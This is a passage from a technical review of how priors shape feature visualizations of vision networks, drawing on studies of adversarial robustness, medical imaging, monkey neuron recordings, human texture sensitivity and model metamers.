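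In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this idea on toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the superposition. The evidence for ResNet18 is indirect. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, as one would expect if those versions had less superposition. Nobody yet knows how to change superposition directly in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis can't show that it causes the vulnerability there.

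If they are right, a noisy picture consists of features that the network uses on photographs, but in a combination that no photograph contains. Removing the noise from one unit's picture would then do less harm than Ilyas and colleagues fear, because each of those features could still appear in its own picture. But removing the noise would hide how easily the unit responds to things it doesn't represent.

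### Putting the prior into the network

Researchers can also discourage non-robust features during training. In adversarial training, an attack alters each training image, within a set limit, to maximize the network's error. The weights are then adjusted to reduce the error on the altered image. If the attack can reverse a faint feature that helps distinguish cats from dogs, relying on that feature increases the network's error.

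Ilyas and colleagues work this out for a linear classifier and two categories with Gaussian distributions. If the features are independent, ordinary training weights each one by its average divided by its variance $\sigma^2$. The faint feature gets a weight of $0.1/0.01 = 10$ and the clear one a weight of $1/1 = 1$, so a picture made without a prior shows the faint feature ten times as strongly. Adversarial training has the same effect as replacing $\sigma^2$ with

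$$\sigma_r^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 + \kappa + \sqrt{\kappa\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\sigma^4}$$

where $\kappa$ grows with the strength of the attack. At $\kappa = 0$ nothing changes. At $\kappa = 1$ the two variances become about 1.11 and 2.62, and the weights about 0.09 and 0.38. The clear feature now has four times the weight of the faint one, and the same plain gradient ascent produces a picture that people can read. Ilyas and colleagues accordingly describe adversarial training as a prior on the features that a classifier learns.

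Deep networks behave similarly. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), the same group applied plain gradient ascent to single units of adversarially trained networks and obtained recognizable shapes and textures without an image prior. Gorton and Lewis would explain this by reduced superposition, which means each unit responds to fewer features.

This readability comes with lower accuracy. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The table shows the accuracy of three convolutional networks on unaltered photographs, by the largest change allowed to a training image (measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images).

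| Changes allowed in training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 76.2% | 78.5% |
| 0.5 | 65.5% | 73.2% | 75.1% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 70.4% | 73.4% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 62.8% | 66.9% |

The ResNet-50 networks date from 2020, and better training methods may have narrowed the gap since. The vision transformer ViT-B/16, a larger and newer design, still dropped from 81.1% to 73.3%.

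Robustness to small changes in an image doesn't guarantee robustness to other changes. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on images with simulated fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. Fog changes an image mostly at low frequencies, which an adversarially trained network relies on more heavily than a normally trained one does.

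Adversarial training produces a different network, so the clean pictures it yields are good evidence about that network's features but don't explain the ordinary network that a company may already be using. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful to people while a network relies on non-robust features, so getting both has to start with training.

### Fine detail in ordinary photographs

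A defender of priors can fairly object that adversarial examples are altered images, so they may not show what a network does with unaltered ones. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs filtered to keep only high frequencies. The images looked plain grey to people, yet the networks classified about 50% of them correctly among 1,000 categories. So the fine detail in photographs contains a lot of information about what they show. This doesn't prove that a network trained on normal photographs uses that detail, since these networks had nothing else to learn from.

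Zhang and colleagues tested networks trained on normal photographs. Of 50,000 photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 alone classified 5,002 correctly, and its adversarially trained counterpart alone classified 2,140 correctly. The researchers then removed high frequencies from both groups and retested the ordinary network. Removing waves that repeat more than 30 times across the image reduced its accuracy on the first group from 100% to 23.7%. Removing only waves that repeat more than 50 times raised its accuracy on the second group from 0% to 31.8%. Fine detail apparently helps the ordinary network classify some photographs correctly and causes it to misclassify others.

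These figures probably exaggerate the effect. Zhang and colleagues chose the groups by whether the network was right, so accuracy could only fall in the first and only rise in the second. Many of the photographs must also be borderline cases, because trimming 2% from the edges moved 738 of the 2,140 out of the second group and 873 new ones in. Still, filtering reduced accuracy much less on the photographs that both networks had classified correctly. With the cut-off of 50, the ordinary network still got 85.1% of them right.

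In another test, Zhang and colleagues added the fine detail from photographs that had misled the network to the coarse structure of photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The wrong answer carried over in only 0.17% of cases. The fine detail had misled the network only in combination with the coarse structure of its own photograph, so a picture of the fine pattern alone, even one made without a prior, would not have revealed its effect.

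### Signals in medical images that people cannot see

The question has practical importance in medicine, where doctors may want to know why a network gave a diagnosis. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment with wrong-looking labels on five collections of small medical images. Networks that had learned only from the invisible changes reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. The target categories were chosen at random, so some of this accuracy may come from the faint traces of visible features that Goh described.

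Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on versions degraded by blur, noise and similar changes. On retinal scans, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on the original images and rose by 33 on the degraded ones. A hospital whose scanners vary a lot might well prefer the adversarially trained network, which also bases its answers on anatomy that a doctor can recognize.

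Gichoya and colleagues found a more troubling signal in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). They trained networks to predict patients' recorded race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists can't do by eye. For X-rays, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from body-mass index alone scored 0.55, so it could not explain the result. The networks kept much of this ability when the researchers filtered out either the fine detail or the coarse structure, and some images without coarse structure no longer looked like X-rays.

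Part of the signal may come from how hospitals make the images. Lotter (2024) found that the settings for taking and processing chest X-rays influence a network's predictions of race. Such a signal counts as real here because it is present in unaltered images and a network can use it. It also survives blurring, so it isn't only high-frequency detail. A prior that keeps coarse structure could therefore still produce a picture where nobody would notice the signal.

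### Sorting by-products from features

The checkerboards are the most likely to be by-products. They result from the layout of the layers, appear without any training, and largely cancel out under random shifts, so removing them hides little about how a network classifies photographs. Patterns that affect only one network, like Nakkiran's, are less clear. The network responds to them, and an attacker can exploit that, but they show nothing it has learned about cats or dogs. If a second network can learn to classify unaltered photographs from a pattern, that pattern is a feature, and a prior that removes it makes the explanation incomplete.

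None of these experiments measures how much of the noise in a typical feature visualization belongs to each kind. Researchers could find out by adding the noisy part of a visualization faintly to photographs of other things, labelling those photographs with the visualization's category, and checking what a new network learns from them. A frequency penalty can't separate the two kinds, because it penalizes a checkerboard and a useful fine texture equally if they have the same frequency and strength.

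## Whether a different prior gives a different account of the same feature

Researchers can test how much of a picture comes from its prior by keeping the feature fixed, changing the prior, and checking whether viewers describe the feature differently. Suppose a generator trained on animals produces a zebra for some feature, and a generator trained on buildings produces a row of railings. Stripes, which appear in both images, are then a better guess at what drives the feature than the animal or the building.

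The linear unit with equal weights on a coarse and a fine wave shows how this test can mislead. Viewers would describe its picture differently with the Gaussian prior than with no prior, so comparing those two would reveal the prior's effect. But the Gaussian prior and the penalty on squared pixel differences both hide the fine wave, so anyone who compared only those two would wrongly conclude that the choice of prior hardly matters.

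Differences between pictures made with different priors can also mislead. Pictures made with a single prior vary with the random start, so a difference between priors is meaningful only if it is larger than that variation. A feature may also respond to several things, and each prior may bring out a different one, in which case both pictures are correct but incomplete.

### One generator, several networks

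Nguyen and colleagues did roughly the reverse of this test, keeping their ImageNet generator and changing the network. The generator produced clear pictures of the output units in a network trained to sort 2.5 million photographs into 205 types of place. The pictures were decent but less sharp for a network trained to recognize 101 human actions from single video frames, perhaps because that network's design differed more from CaffeNet's, or because ImageNet mostly shows objects and the videos show people doing things.

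They also compared their pictures of units inside the places network with results from a method that uses no generator. An earlier team had covered small parts of real photographs to find the regions that excited each unit, then asked people to label what those regions had in common. The generator's pictures generally fitted the labels and sometimes added to them. For example, the pictures suggested that a unit for television screens also responds to the people on the screen.

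Together with the earlier test on altered photographs, these results rule out the simplest concern, that the generator turns every unit into an ordinary ImageNet object. They provide less evidence about the details. ImageNet photographs contain plenty of rooms, streets and landscapes in the background, so the generator can easily produce pictures of places. The generator also has much in common with the networks. According to *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019), generators of this family start from the features of a convolutional network and so represent images in a similar way to such networks. A generator trained without those features would be a more independent check.

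It remains unclear, for example, whether a lawn mower unit responds to grass. Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in a synthetic picture for the unit is better evidence of this than grass in a photograph would be. But their generator learned from photographs of mowers on grass, so it may add grass to a picture of a mower even if the unit doesn't respond to it. A generator trained on many pictures of grass, but none of grass under a lawn mower, would help settle the question.

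### One feature, several priors

The experiment in which Zhou and colleagues strengthened a text's influence, and the images changed while the activation barely moved, comes closer to the test. They drew images from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x) + \eta t(x)} = \big[\,p(x)\, e^{\eta t(x)}\big]\, e^{\beta a(x)}$$

where $t(x)$ measures how well an image fits a fixed text and $\eta$ is the strength of the text's influence. The part in square brackets doesn't depend on the feature, so it is itself a prior, one that favours photographs fitting the text. Raising $\eta$ changes the prior and leaves the feature alone.

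The text described an underwater photograph of a great white shark with its mouth slightly open. Zhou and colleagues then replaced the text with a reference photograph and rewarded images for matching it pixel by pixel. The images became near-copies of the photograph while activation stayed roughly constant.

Researchers studying an unknown feature wouldn't choose a shark prior, so the experiment doesn't show how far ordinary priors mislead people. The images may also have shared some patch or texture that activated the feature. Zhou and colleagues compared them as whole scenes, which would not reveal a small shared detail.

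Their comparison of two diffusion models, one trained on ImageNet and one only on faces, is a more realistic change of prior. They compared only image quality, so we don't know whether viewers would have described the features differently. The scores do show that good image quality is poor evidence that a prior suits the feature. A face-only prior is a strange choice for 100 randomly chosen features, yet its pictures beat MACO's on both measures, by 0.48 to 0.42 and by 6.74 to 4.49.

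Zhou and colleagues also compared pictures from several methods for the same 100 features. DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt, often produced quite different subjects from the other methods. EnergyDPS, their own diffusion method, stayed closer to the top photographs and to MACO's pictures. Its agreement with the photographs is only somewhat reassuring, because they came from ImageNet, which the diffusion model was trained on. Its agreement with MACO is more reassuring, because MACO takes only an average amplitude spectrum from photographs.

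Zhou and colleagues show an example neuron for which each method gave a different answer, and the top photographs gave yet another. They think the neuron mixes several features. If so, the disagreement is informative, and a researcher who used only one method would have missed it.

### Starting images that remain visible

The starting image for the optimization can also introduce a prior. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualized features inside Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. They artificially amplified the chosen feature while the model generated a starting image, then adjusted that image by gradient ascent to activate the feature more strongly. When they started from random noise instead, all 12 of the channels and SAE features they tried produced only noise.

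The same feature can be active at different stages of the model's work, so they made separate pictures for up to three stages. One feature's pictures showed human figures at two stages, with activations of up to 6.7 and 3.4. At another stage the activation reached only 1.8, and the pictures were plain and resembled the starting image. When the optimization fails to activate a feature, the picture mostly reflects the prior. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar failure in DEXTER, a method that searches for a prompt made of actual words. Its best picture of one feature reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. A reader who sees only the picture cannot notice this, so published pictures should come with their activations.

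Another feature's pictures contained coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, in every run and at every stage. Its starting images had no consistent diagonals, and the photographs and artworks that activated it shared a diagonal layout but no object or texture. This is good evidence that the diagonals came from the feature rather than the prior.

For a third feature, changing the prior changed the description. With weak random movements, its pictures looked like a muddy crowd, and with stronger ones they looked like cables. Szokalski and Modrzejewski prefer the cable description because cable-like shapes also appear in the feature's dataset examples. They suggest that the stronger prior helped the search escape a poor local peak. That seems plausible, but no one could have told from the pictures alone which description was better.

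They also noticed that one channel's house-like image was misleading, because unrelated channels produced the same house from the same random starting point. Someone who had looked only at that channel might well have called it a house detector.

The effect of changing the prior can be compared with the normal variation between runs. Bladon and Bent made pictures for TRIBE v2, a network that predicts brain activity, and changed only the random starting point between runs. The exact shapes varied, but the kind of picture stayed the same. All five pictures for an area that responds to motion had streaks like those in a photograph of a speeding car, even though every input was a still image. If a different prior produced leaves instead of streaks, for example, that change would be well outside the normal variation. But the similarity between runs isn't evidence that the prior has no effect,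 because all five runs used the same prior.

### Two generators for the same place in the brain

In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran the test on living brains, recording from electrodes in the visual cortex of two macaque monkeys. They start from the familiar puzzle that one neuron may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

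Wang and Ponce ran two searches at once for each recording site. One used DeePSim, Nguyen and colleagues' generator, which tends to produce textures without whole objects. The other used BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures centred on an object. The monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second while the electrode recorded how fast the neurons fired. An algorithm then kept the codes of the images that evoked faster firing, varied them and proposed new ones, usually for dozens of rounds. The search had to work by trial and error because no gradient is available in a brain. They mixed the two sets of images at random so that changes in the monkey's alertness would affect both searches equally.

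They kept 154 sessions in three areas: V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex; V4, a middle stage; and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT), a later stage that helps recognize objects. The table shows how often each search clearly raised the firing rate.

| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

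A researcher using only the object generator might have concluded that these V1 sites had no clear preference, but the texture generator revealed one. This is direct evidence that a strong prior can hide a feature, at least in early vision, where neurons respond to small, simple patterns.

In PIT, the two generators worked about equally well but often gave different pictures. At one site, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and the object generator produced a bird-like creature on grass. The two pictures made the neurons fire at about the same rate. Most people who saw only the second picture would have guessed that the site detects birds. The curve of the bird's neck matches the edge of the brown surface, and Wang and Ponce think the site responds to this edge. At another site, the two pictures shared an orange-red patch in the same position but little else.

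To check this across sites, they estimated which parts of the images best explained the firing. These maps agreed better between the two generators at the same site (median correlation 0.13) than between different sites (0.004). They also used a network to score how similar the final images were. Pairs from the same site averaged 0.414 and pairs from different sites 0.397, with standard deviations of about 0.08. The difference is statistically significant but small. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, a same-site pair would score higher than a different-site pair only about 56% of the time. A whole-image score would understate the similarity between images that share only a small patch, but the generator evidently had far more influence than the site on how the images looked overall.

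Most of the recordings also picked up several neighbouring neurons at once, so two different pictures may sometimes have excited different neurons. The generators differ in design and training as well as in the images they favour, and Wang and Ponce acknowledge that they can't tell which difference matters most. They advise using more than one generator to avoid overinterpreting the biases of any one.

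Wang and Ponce ran the same comparison on artificial networks, where the texture generator reached higher activations in every layer, even the last, whose units represent whole objects. They attribute this to these networks' known tendency to rely on texture. The shared ancestry of DeePSim and convolutional networks could also explain part of it, because a search is easier when small changes to the code change the unit's activation smoothly. Whatever the cause, the prior that gives the most realistic pictures did not produce the highest activations.

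### Photographs or artificial patterns

Vision scientists have argued for decades about a similar choice, whether to study neurons with natural images or with artificial patterns such as gratings and noise. In *A natural approach to studying vision*, Felsen and Dan (2005) argue for natural images because the aim is to understand how the brain handles what an animal encounters, but most ideas about sensory processing came from experiments with simple artificial stimuli. This is close to the argument for natural-image priors.

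Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, agree that the visual system evolved to process natural images, and they want a model that predicts responses to any stimulus, including natural scenes. But they object to inferring from that aim that experiments should use photographs or films as stimuli. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* supports them with a practical example. Models of human vision fitted to collections of natural images got some basic visual effects wrong, such as how one pattern makes another harder to see. Simple artificial patterns exposed the errors and suggested how to correct them.

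Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, thinks the two sides are closer than they appear. If a neuron simply adds up its inputs, its responses to a set of gratings can predict its response to any image. This fails beyond the first stages of vision, where many neurons respond only to a narrow range of patterns that random noise almost never contains. Natural images are a quicker way to find patterns that these neurons respond to. But Victor notes that synthetic images from machine-vision methods can drive such neurons harder than any photograph, and that they reveal errors in models that photographs don't.

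This suggests that with artificial networks, too, it makes sense to use natural-looking images first to find out roughly what a feature responds to, and then to test that idea with images no camera would produce. The study of curve detectors did this by following its visualizations with drawn curves.

Language can also serve as a prior, and it suits some features better than others. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used networks that predict the firing of individual monkey neurons. For each neuron, a language model described the photographs that the network predicted would excite or suppress it most, and an image generator made new pictures from the description. In 96% of cases in V4, pictures meant to excite a neuron produced a higher predicted response than 95% of natural images, and results in V1 were similar. Pictures meant to suppress a neuron produced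 a lower predicted response than 95% of natural images in almost 98% of cases in V4, but in only 56% in V1. Lad and colleagues suspect that what suppresses V1 neurons is hard to describe in words. Because the photographs, the generated pictures and the predicting networks all depend on natural images, the method could easily miss a neuron's response to anything else.

The choice of images can also affect which neurons get studied. Wang and Ponce worked only with sites that visibly responded to images, so a neuron that responds only to unusual images would have been excluded before either generator was used to search for them. Szokalski and Modrzejewski likewise continued with the features whose starting images looked most promising.

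### Random directions and untrained networks

Comparing priors reveals a bias only if the priors differ in that bias. To measure how much meaning a prior adds, researchers can apply it to something that has none. Random directions in a layer's activations are the obvious candidates, and *Feature Visualization* reports that they "often seem interpretable", though less often than single units do. It gives no figures, and its examples are hand-picked. It also cites two earlier results that conflict. One team found random directions just as meaningful as single units, while another found single units interpretable more often than random directions.

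A legible picture of a random direction can come from the network itself rather than the prior. In a layer with 500 channels, a random direction gives each channel a random weight, and the largest weight is typically about three times the usual size. An image that strongly excites that channel will also activate the direction. The picture may then show a real feature of the network, and attributing it to the prior would overstate the prior's effect.

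An untrained network avoids this problem because it has learned nothing. A recognizable object in one of its pictures must come from the prior, the layout of the network or the viewer's imagination. A good control would compare pictures of trained features, random directions and units of an untrained network, all made with the same prior, settings and number of runs. The researchers would shuffle the pictures and show them to people who didn't know which was which.

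Suppose that viewers see a clear concept in a share $u$ of the pictures from the untrained network, and that a share $m$ of the trained features would give a clear picture without any help from the prior. If the two are independent, the share $r$ of trained features that look clear is

$$r = u + (1-u)\,m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{r-u}{1-u}$$

A comparison by Zhou and colleagues gives a rough estimate of $m$. They used EnergyDPS to make four images for each of 100 random SAE features and 100 random neurons, and the AI model GPT-5.4 rated how clear a concept each set shared. It rated the concept as reasonably clear for 74% of the SAE features and 28% of the neurons. The prior was the same for both, so it can't explain the whole difference. Neurons respond to real patterns, so the prior alone would probably produce a clear concept in at most 28% of cases. With $r = 0.74$ and $u = 0.28$,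 $m$ is 0.46/0.72, or about 64%.

If that is right, most of these SAE features would look clear without the prior's help. The estimate relies on a single AI rater, and it assumes that pictures of a neuron, which mixes several patterns, are at least as clear as pictures of a meaningless direction. It also counts a concept as clear whether or not it is correct, so a feature for curved edges whose pictures always showed a bird would count as a success.

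## Which image patterns the human eye is sensitive to

Whichever prior researchers use, the viewer's visual system acts as a second filter, making some patterns obvious and others nearly invisible. In the Gaussian prior's picture of the linear unit that weights a coarse and a fine wave equally, the fine wave has a contrast of only about 0.4%, even if the coarse wave runs from black to white. A viewer who needs a contrast of 1% to see the fine wave will miss it.

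Viewers can also miss patterns that no prior has weakened. Vision scientists, often using artificial textures, have found that people are most sensitive to the image statistics that vary most between photographs, so viewers have the same bias towards photographs as the prior.

### Why sensitivity might follow the statistics of photographs

The efficient coding hypothesis holds that sensory systems use their limited resources to capture as much information as possible about the scenes they normally encounter. *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing* (Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues, 2014) points out that this hypothesis makes opposite predictions depending on which resource is scarce.

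Near the eye, vision is limited mainly by the capacity to send signals to the brain. Suppose a channel can carry 100 distinct levels. If a signal ranges from 0 to 1,000, the levels are 10 units apart, but if it ranges from 0 to 100, they are 1 unit apart. A change in the signal that varies more therefore has to be larger to register.

Deeper in the brain, the scarce resource is samples. To judge how regular a texture is, the brain has to estimate a statistic from a small piece of the scene, and the estimate is noisy. If the statistic and the noise both follow bell curves, with standard deviations $\sigma$ and $n$, the estimate carries

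$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\right)$$

bits of information. Take two statistics, one with $\sigma = 1$ and one with $\sigma = 0.1$, and let the noise be $n = 1$ for both. Halving the noise adds 0.66 bits for the first and only 0.02 bits for the second. The brain should therefore spend its effort on the statistic that varies more between scenes, and people should notice smaller changes in it. Hermundstad and colleagues sum this up as "variance is salience".

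A statistic can also be uninformative because simpler ones already predict it. In *Local statistics in natural scenes predict the saliency of synthetic textures*, Tkačik, Prentice and colleagues (2010) sorted complex statistics of natural scenes by whether they were informative. People readily saw the informative ones in artificial textures and hardly noticed the others.

### Thresholds for artificial textures

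Hermundstad and colleagues tested this numerically. They took 724 photographs of natural scenes, cut them into patches, filtered out the average $1/f$ spectrum, and made the brighter half of the pixels in each patch white and the darker half black. Then they slid a two-by-two-pixel window over each patch and counted how often each of the 16 possible patterns appeared.

These counts reduce to a few correlations. The simplest compare two pixels. If 70% of horizontal neighbours in a patch have the same colour and 30% differ, the horizontal correlation is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Other correlations involve three pixels in an L shape, or all four at once. The horizontal and vertical correlations varied most from patch to patch, followed by the diagonal correlations, the four-pixel correlation and finally the three-pixel correlations.

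To test people, the researchers generated textures that had a chosen correlation but were otherwise as random as possible. In each trial, a strip appeared for 0.12 seconds near one edge of a square, and the viewer had to say which edge. Either the strip was textured and the rest of the square was random pixels, or the reverse. A viewer's threshold was the correlation strength at which they scored halfway between guessing and perfect. Each of the four viewers made 47,520 judgements.

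Viewers' sensitivities followed the same order as the variation in photographs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the two lists of numbers scored 0.987 to 0.999, depending on how the researchers had processed the photographs. Any two lists of positive numbers score well above 0 on this scale, and even (1, 2) and (2, 1) score 0.8, so the match is slightly less impressive than it sounds. But the researchers calculated that a match this close would arise by chance at most three times in 10,000. People's general preference for horizontal and vertical lines is also too small to explain the result. It usually makes a difference of 10% to 20%, whereas viewers were about 50% more sensitive to horizontal and vertical pairs than to diagonal ones.

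Tesileanu, Conte and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures*, added a middle grey. A window of four pixels then has 81 possible patterns, and describing a texture takes 66 numbers. Of these, 48 describe correlations between three or four pixels. These correlations vary little in photographs, and in most cases people were too insensitive to them for the researchers to measure a reliable threshold. Two more numbers describe the overall mix of black, grey and white, which the researchers held fixed. The detailed test therefore covered the remaining 16, which describe pairs of pixels.

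Tesileanu and colleagues measured 311 thresholds for different mixtures of these pair correlations and compared them with predictions from photographs, adjusting only one overall scale to fit the viewers. Half of the predictions were within 13% of the measured threshold. When they shuffled the thresholds at random, the typical error was between 24% and 31%. A stricter comparison, which accounted for similar mixtures having similar thresholds, gave chance errors of 16% to 22%. So photographs do predict what people notice, but part of the accuracy comes from how smoothly thresholds vary across mixtures.

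The viewers' thresholds also shared some symmetries with photographs. Flipping a texture or turning it by 90 degrees changed neither the prediction nor the measured threshold.

### Where the predictions fail

The data suggest that doubling a statistic's standard deviation lowers its threshold to between 51% and 57% of its old value, a slightly weaker effect than the halving expected if thresholds were inversely proportional to variation. Viewers were worse than predicted at seeing the correlations that vary least in photographs. The predicted thresholds were typically about 9% too low for textures with a single kind of correlation, but almost exactly right on average for mixtures. People seem to be a little better at noticing two regularities together than their thresholds for each one would suggest.

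Swapping black and white changed the viewers' thresholds but not the predictions. Tesileanu and colleagues attribute this mismatch to their preparation of the photographs, which removed most of the natural difference between bright and dark.

That preparation also limits what the texture studies can show about feature visualization. The researchers removed the $1/f$ spectrum and evened out the contrast before measuring anything. Tesileanu and colleagues had a good reason to remove the spectrum, because small eye movements normally do similar filtering and a flash of 0.12 seconds is too short for them. But smoothness penalties, Fourier preconditioning and MACO impose that spectrum on a picture. The studies show that people see some local patterns far better than others, and that photographs largely predict which ones, but they therefore don't show how people react to a picture with the wrong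 spectrum.

A prior pulls each image statistic towards its usual value in photographs, whereas people are most sensitive to the statistics that most often depart from their usual values. These can conflict, as in MACO, which gives all its pictures the same amplitude spectrum. The spectrum determines how strongly an image's pixels correlate at every distance and angle, averaged over the whole image. No two MACO pictures can therefore differ in these averages, although parts of the pictures can. This removes a kind of difference between features that people are especially good at seeing.

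### Telling real patches from imitations

Gerhard, Wichmann and Bethge (2013), in *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics*, tested how much people know about the finer structure of photographs. They showed people two mosaics of 64 tiny patches each, one made from photographs and the other from imitations, and asked them to choose the one made from photographs.

The researchers made the imitations by shuffling the real patches in a way that preserved only the structure a given statistical model captures. For the simplest model, they split each patch into components that don't correlate with one another, then randomly swapped each component's values among the 64 patches. This preserves the correlations between pairs of pixels but destroys any more complicated structure. If people were sensitive only to these correlations, they would have to guess and would be right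 50% of the time.

The table shows how often people chose correctly, averaged over the three smallest patch sizes.

| What the imitations preserved | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Correlations between pairs of pixels | 96% |
| The strengths of edge-like components, but not how they combine | 94% |
| Each patch's amplitude spectrum, with random phases | 84% |
| Natural amplitudes and natural phases, but no link between the two | 73% |
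| A detailed model that sorts patches into 16 groups | 56% |

The first row matters most for feature visualization because its model contains the same information as the Gaussian prior, namely how every pair of pixels varies together. People almost always recognized imitations that preserved only this information, even in patches a few pixels wide. The detailed model's imitations fooled people in the smallest patches, but in the largest patches tested, people still chose correctly 73.6% of the time. In general, the more accurately a model described photographs, the harder its imitations were to spot.

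People spotted the imitations largely by their contrast. Real patches range from almost uniform to containing a strong edge, and the simpler models lose this variety. When Gerhard and colleagues scrambled all the pixels in each mosaic, which destroyed every shape, people still recognized the two simplest imitations nearly perfectly. When the researchers gave the imitations the same variety of contrast as the real patches, people still chose correctly between 62% and 74% of the time, depending on the model, so they were also using shapes.

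This may help explain why people rated pictures from a diffusion model as clearer than pictures with a fixed amplitude spectrum. A diffusion model reproduces far more of what people expect from a photograph. But people can tell that a picture is artificial and still recognize what it shows, as they immediately do with a cartoon dog.

### Edges, textures and the second visual area

Part of this sensitivity arises early in the brain. V1 passes most of its output to V2, the second stage of visual processing in the cortex. In recordings from macaque monkeys, about 63% of V2 neurons fire noticeably more for artificial images that reproduce many statistics of a photographed texture, such as stone or honeycomb, than for noise with the same amplitude spectrum. The figure for V1 neurons is 15%. Brain scans of people show a similar difference between V1 and V2.

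The textures that most increase the activity of V2 neurons also tend to be the easiest for people to tell apart from noise. Across 15 textures, the correlation is 0.62. For V1 it is 0.21, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few textures. The most useful cue for telling textures from noise is that coarse and fine detail tend to occur in the same place, as they do at a sharp edge.

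People barely notice most correlations between three or four neighbouring pixels, but they are very sensitive to complicated patterns that extend over larger areas and often occur in photographs. This is probably because a window of two by two pixels is too small to contain a long contour, or to show that a coarse change in brightness coincides with a fine one.

People's sensitivity to naturalistic texture depends mainly on fine detail, according to *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies*. Penalizing fine detail may therefore make outlines easier to read but textures harder.

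### Phase and amplitude in human vision

Fel and colleagues fixed the amplitudes and adjusted the phases because, they write, people recognize objects by phase rather than amplitude. They cite five papers in support, but the findings in those papers are not all consistent.

One of the five, *Image phase or amplitude* (Guyader, Chauvin and colleagues, 2004), argues for nearly the opposite. The most numerous cells in the visual cortex respond to a wave's amplitude and ignore its phase, so Guyader and colleagues asked whether amplitude alone is enough to sort scenes into categories. They concluded from computer simulations and experiments with people that it is, at least for a quick glance.

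Another of the five is *Rapid visual categorization of natural scene contexts with equalized amplitude spectrum*, by Joubert, Rousselet and colleagues (2009). They gave photographs the same brightness, contrast and spectral energy, much as MACO does with its pictures, and asked people whether each scene was natural or man-made. They concluded that people may use the amplitude spectrum to sort scenes faster. In a second experiment, they degraded the phases and measured how much people's performance suffered.

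The case for amplitude depends heavily on the task. Loschky and Larson (2008), in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization, including the Natural/Man-made distinction*, note that the supporting studies asked people to choose between two broad categories, such as natural and man-made. Amplitude separates these two unusually well because buildings are full of horizontal and vertical lines. In earlier experiments with more specific categories, randomizing the phases made people much worse at sorting scenes. Loschky and Larson conclude that people need to know where things are in an image even to tell natural scenes from man-made ones.

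*The role of low-level image features in the affective categorization* compares how well people and a simple classifier categorize images. Using only amplitudes, the classifier distinguished photographs of injuries or disgusting things from neutral ones with 70% to 75% accuracy. People who briefly saw images with swapped amplitude spectra did much worse than people who saw the originals, but amplitude on its own contributed very little to their performance and seemed to help only in combination with the right phases. Faces may be an exception, because they provide the best evidence that amplitude helps people categorize images.

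Fel and colleagues are therefore mostly right about people, although amplitude plays some part. But Gerhard and colleagues note that the amplitude spectrum determines most of the appearance of very small patches. MACO fixes only the spectrum of the whole image, so it can still change how each small region looks.

But we can't infer which patterns a network relies on from how people recognize images. The classifier given only amplitudes found information that people hardly used, and a deep network trained on the same photographs could find it too. MACO fixes the amplitudes at their average values in every picture. This makes good use of the viewer's abilities, but it may also hide a difference between what the network uses and what the viewer sees.

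### Images that a network treats as equivalent

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues measured such differences directly in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. Feather and colleagues made model metamers, images that produce nearly the same activations in a network as a given photograph.

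Researchers made each metamer by starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step until the activations at a chosen stage of the network matched those for a photograph. All later stages then matched too, so the network gave both images the same label. People sorted the images into 16 categories. If they ignored the same differences between images as the network does, they would put a metamer in the same category as the original photograph.

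People could mostly recognize metamers from early stages. But their accuracy fell from stage to stage, and at the last stages it was close to the roughly 6% expected from guessing. Many of these late-stage images looked like noise. People's mistakes had no detectable pattern, so the metamers don't seem to have given them even a rough idea of the right category. The result was similar in all ten standard vision networks, including some trained on much larger collections of images, and in networks trained without category labels. Late-stage metamers from networks that recognize spoken words also sounded like noise to people.

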